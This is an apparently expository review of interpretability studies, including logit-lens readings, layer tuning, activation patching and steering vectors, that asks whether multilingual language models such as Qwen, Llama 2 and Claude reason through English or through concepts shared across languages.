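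Neither measure detects reasoning, so the label for the middle phase is an interpretation. The high cosine similarities are hard to assess without a comparison between unrelated questions. Each prompt contains the same long instructions, translated into its language, and these probably dominate the average over tokens. Two prompts with different questions might therefore score almost as high. Directions that all hidden states share could raise the scores further.

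Qwen often answered Spanish and French prompts in English. On the exam questions, it replied in Spanish to only 0.3% of the Spanish prompts and in French to 0.9% of the French ones. When the output is English, an English reading in the middle layers is no evidence that the model settles on an answer in English before translating it into another language.

In Bloom, by contrast, the logit lens gave English a probability below 0.1 throughout for non-English prompts. Yet the cosine similarities between the hidden states of translated prompts were 0.97–0.99 in the middle layers, before falling as low as 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. Hidden states can therefore be similar across languages even when the logit lens does not decode them as English. However, Bloom answered only 16% of these four-option questions correctly, so it may not show how a capable model works.

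### Tuning the last layers

Tamo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the last two or three layers of Qwen (the paper gives both numbers) and compared this with other choices. These are the results for exam questions in another language with English instructions:

| Layers tuned | Replies in the question's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| A random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |
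| The last few | 99.6% | 74.4% |

Tuning only the last few layers takes little compute and effectively makes the model keep to a language, but it is a weak test of the proposed phases. The last layers feed almost directly into the unembedding, so tuning them could change the output language no matter where the model normally selects it. The researchers tuned only the last one to five layers, so they didn't test the boundary at layer 55, which would have meant tuning the last nine.

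The comparison with random layers doesn't locate language control either. On these prompts, tuning random layers also produced the right language, but it destroyed the model's ability to answer. This shows that tuning the wrong layers can damage the model, but those layers may still influence language.

After tuning, Tamo and colleagues checked that the cosines in the middle layers had stayed the same, and took this as evidence that they had isolated language control. But they had frozen those layers, and later layers can't affect earlier ones, so the same prompts must produce the same hidden states there, whatever the tuned layers do.

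### Patching the language and the word separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested when the output language and the meaning of a word start to affect the answer. They ran two translation prompts through the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then patched the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs, the most probable output changed as follows:

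| Layer patched | Output | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | The language and the word |

The last position therefore receives the output language before it receives the word to translate. In the middle range, the patch carries over the instruction to answer in Italian, and attention then transfers the meaning "lemon" from the unpatched French word.

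This order complicates the idea that the model finds an English answer before turning to the target language. Wendler and colleagues saw English rise in the lens readings from around the middle of the network, about layer 16 in this model, but information about the target language is already at the last position by then. The top lens token changes from English to Chinese much later, even though patching at layer 17 or later is enough to determine both the language and the word. This late change therefore seems to mark where the model converts the answer into a Chinese token rather than where it selects Chinese.

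The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts.

Their next experiment asked whether the model has one representation of "book" or a separate one for each language. They patched the hidden state at the word itself, from a given layer upwards. If the state for a word is the sum of a concept and a language, averaging it over k languages gives

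average state = BOOK + (language 1 + … + language k) / k

which leaves the concept intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. The researchers averaged over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words and put the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the right Chinese word went up compared with patching from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit seems to come from the mix of languages. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The models could also write good definitions from averaged states.

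This is strong evidence that the models share representations across languages, at least for the simple, mostly concrete words in the study. But it doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model translated each language's word for "book" into English first, the five states would also agree, and averaging them would be just as harmless.

### Steering with English sentences

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the representation the languages share is English. They studied Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, and had the models write whole sentences instead of single words. In one example, Llama continued a French sentence about a boat. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English word before "du" or "le".

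They then counted how often the English equivalent of a generated word appeared in the readings. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often had an English reading, while function words rarely did in Llama and Aya. Some matches are ambiguous because both languages spell the word the same way, as English and Dutch do with "water".

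Schut and colleagues tested causation with steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal". They made each vector by contrasting sentences that contained the word with other sentences in the same language. They then added it, along with a second vector for the desired output language, while the model continued an open-ended prompt. They counted a trial as successful if the model produced a coherent sentence containing the target word. English vectors generally worked better than vectors from other languages, including the output language.

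Schut and colleagues argue that if the concepts were shared, vectors from every language should steer equally well. But this assumes that researchers can estimate the concept equally well from each language. A model trained on far more English may represent English sentences more consistently, so averaging them would give a less noisy vector. That vector could then steer better even if the concept is shared across languages.

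One could check this with the averaging method of Dumas and colleagues. If noise is the problem, a vector averaged over Dutch, French, German and Mandarin sentences should perform as well as the English one. If the English vector still performs better, the case for an English-leaning space is stronger.

Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, which fits the idea that the languages share a representation of the fact and that the output language is represented separately. The models tended to answer these mixtures in English, but that may reflect a preference for English output and doesn't show that the fact is stored in English.

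### A Chinese question about opposites

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small") and answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the two English words with "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长, the Chinese word for "long".

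The English lens vectors therefore affect a Chinese answer. But the swap doesn't show that Claude represents an English word. For one pair of vectors, Gurnee and colleagues' formula simplifies to

h′ = h + (a − b)(v(long) − v(big))

where a and b are the amounts of "big" and "long" in the hidden state. Suppose each lens vector is the sum of a concept and a language, so that v(big) = BIG + ENGLISH and v(long) = LONG + ENGLISH. The language cancels out, and the swap adds a multiple of LONG − BIG. The Chinese vectors for 大 and 长 would give the same direction. Under this assumption, the swap moves a concept that both languages share, although the researchers chose it with English words.

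The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readings, so Claude might use this direction to select the output language. That is uncertain, because Claude still continued the passage in Spanish after the earlier swap of "Spanish" for "French".

### Why English tokens might win the reading

The outside researcher who reviewed the J-lens work found these multilingual results only mildly interesting and suggested that the readings could be misleading. The vectors for "flower" and 花 might be similar and differ mainly by a language component. If the English vectors are also slightly longer, perhaps because English tokens are more common, English words would tend to rank highest.

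The effect could be large. A token's score is

score = ‖u‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(u, h)

In Llama 2 70B, Wendler and colleagues found that the token vectors have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The normalised hidden state has a length of about 90. If two token vectors both have a cosine of 0.1 with the hidden state, but one has average length and the other is one standard deviation longer, their scores are about 13.7 and 15.8, ignoring the learned scaling in the normalisation step. The longer one therefore gets about eight times the probability. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't show whether English vectors are longer than Chinese ones.

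English tokens could also win because they lie closer to the shared concept, as Wendler and colleagues themselves propose. Take vectors with one coordinate for the concept and one for the language:

| Hidden state | Score of "flower" = (1.2, 1) | Score of 花 = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), concept only | 12 | 10 |
| (10, −3), after a layer adds Chinese | 9 | 13 |

The first hidden state contains no English, yet the logit lens gives "flower" about seven times the probability of 花. The English word remains more probable until a later layer adds the language. This reproduces the main pattern in the readings without any translation from English.

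If greater vector length were the whole explanation, and common tokens had the longest vectors, English function words should appear in the readings at least as often as nouns. Schut and colleagues found that they appeared less often in Llama and Aya. Closeness to a concept fits this result better, because words such as "the" and "of" have little meaning for two languages to share.

Neither version explains why English lost its lead when Llama 2 had to repeat a Chinese word. The token vectors were the same as in the translation task, but the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's, or faster. A fixed advantage for English tokens therefore doesn't always put them ahead. The hidden states must have contained more Chinese-specific information than in the translation task, perhaps because the model could copy the input token directly.

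This problem doesn't affect the patching results of Dumas and colleagues, who measured the model's own output without a lens. It also doesn't affect the steering results, because the vectors came from hidden states and not from the unembedding. But the patching results aren't evidence for English specifically, and the steering advantage could come from better estimates of the concept. The evidence for shared concepts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these concepts are English.

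Rescaling all token vectors to the same length before applying the lens would test the first version of the explanation. To distinguish an English word from a concept that merely lies near one, researchers could test foreign words that share a single English translation, such as French "ressort" (a metal spring) and "printemps" (the season). If the model reduced "ressort" to the English word "spring", it would sometimes translate it into Chinese as the season. A model that kept a separate concept should avoid this mistake, even if the lens showed "spring" for both words. But a model could also avoid it by keeping extra information alongside the English word, so finding such errors would be more informative than finding none.
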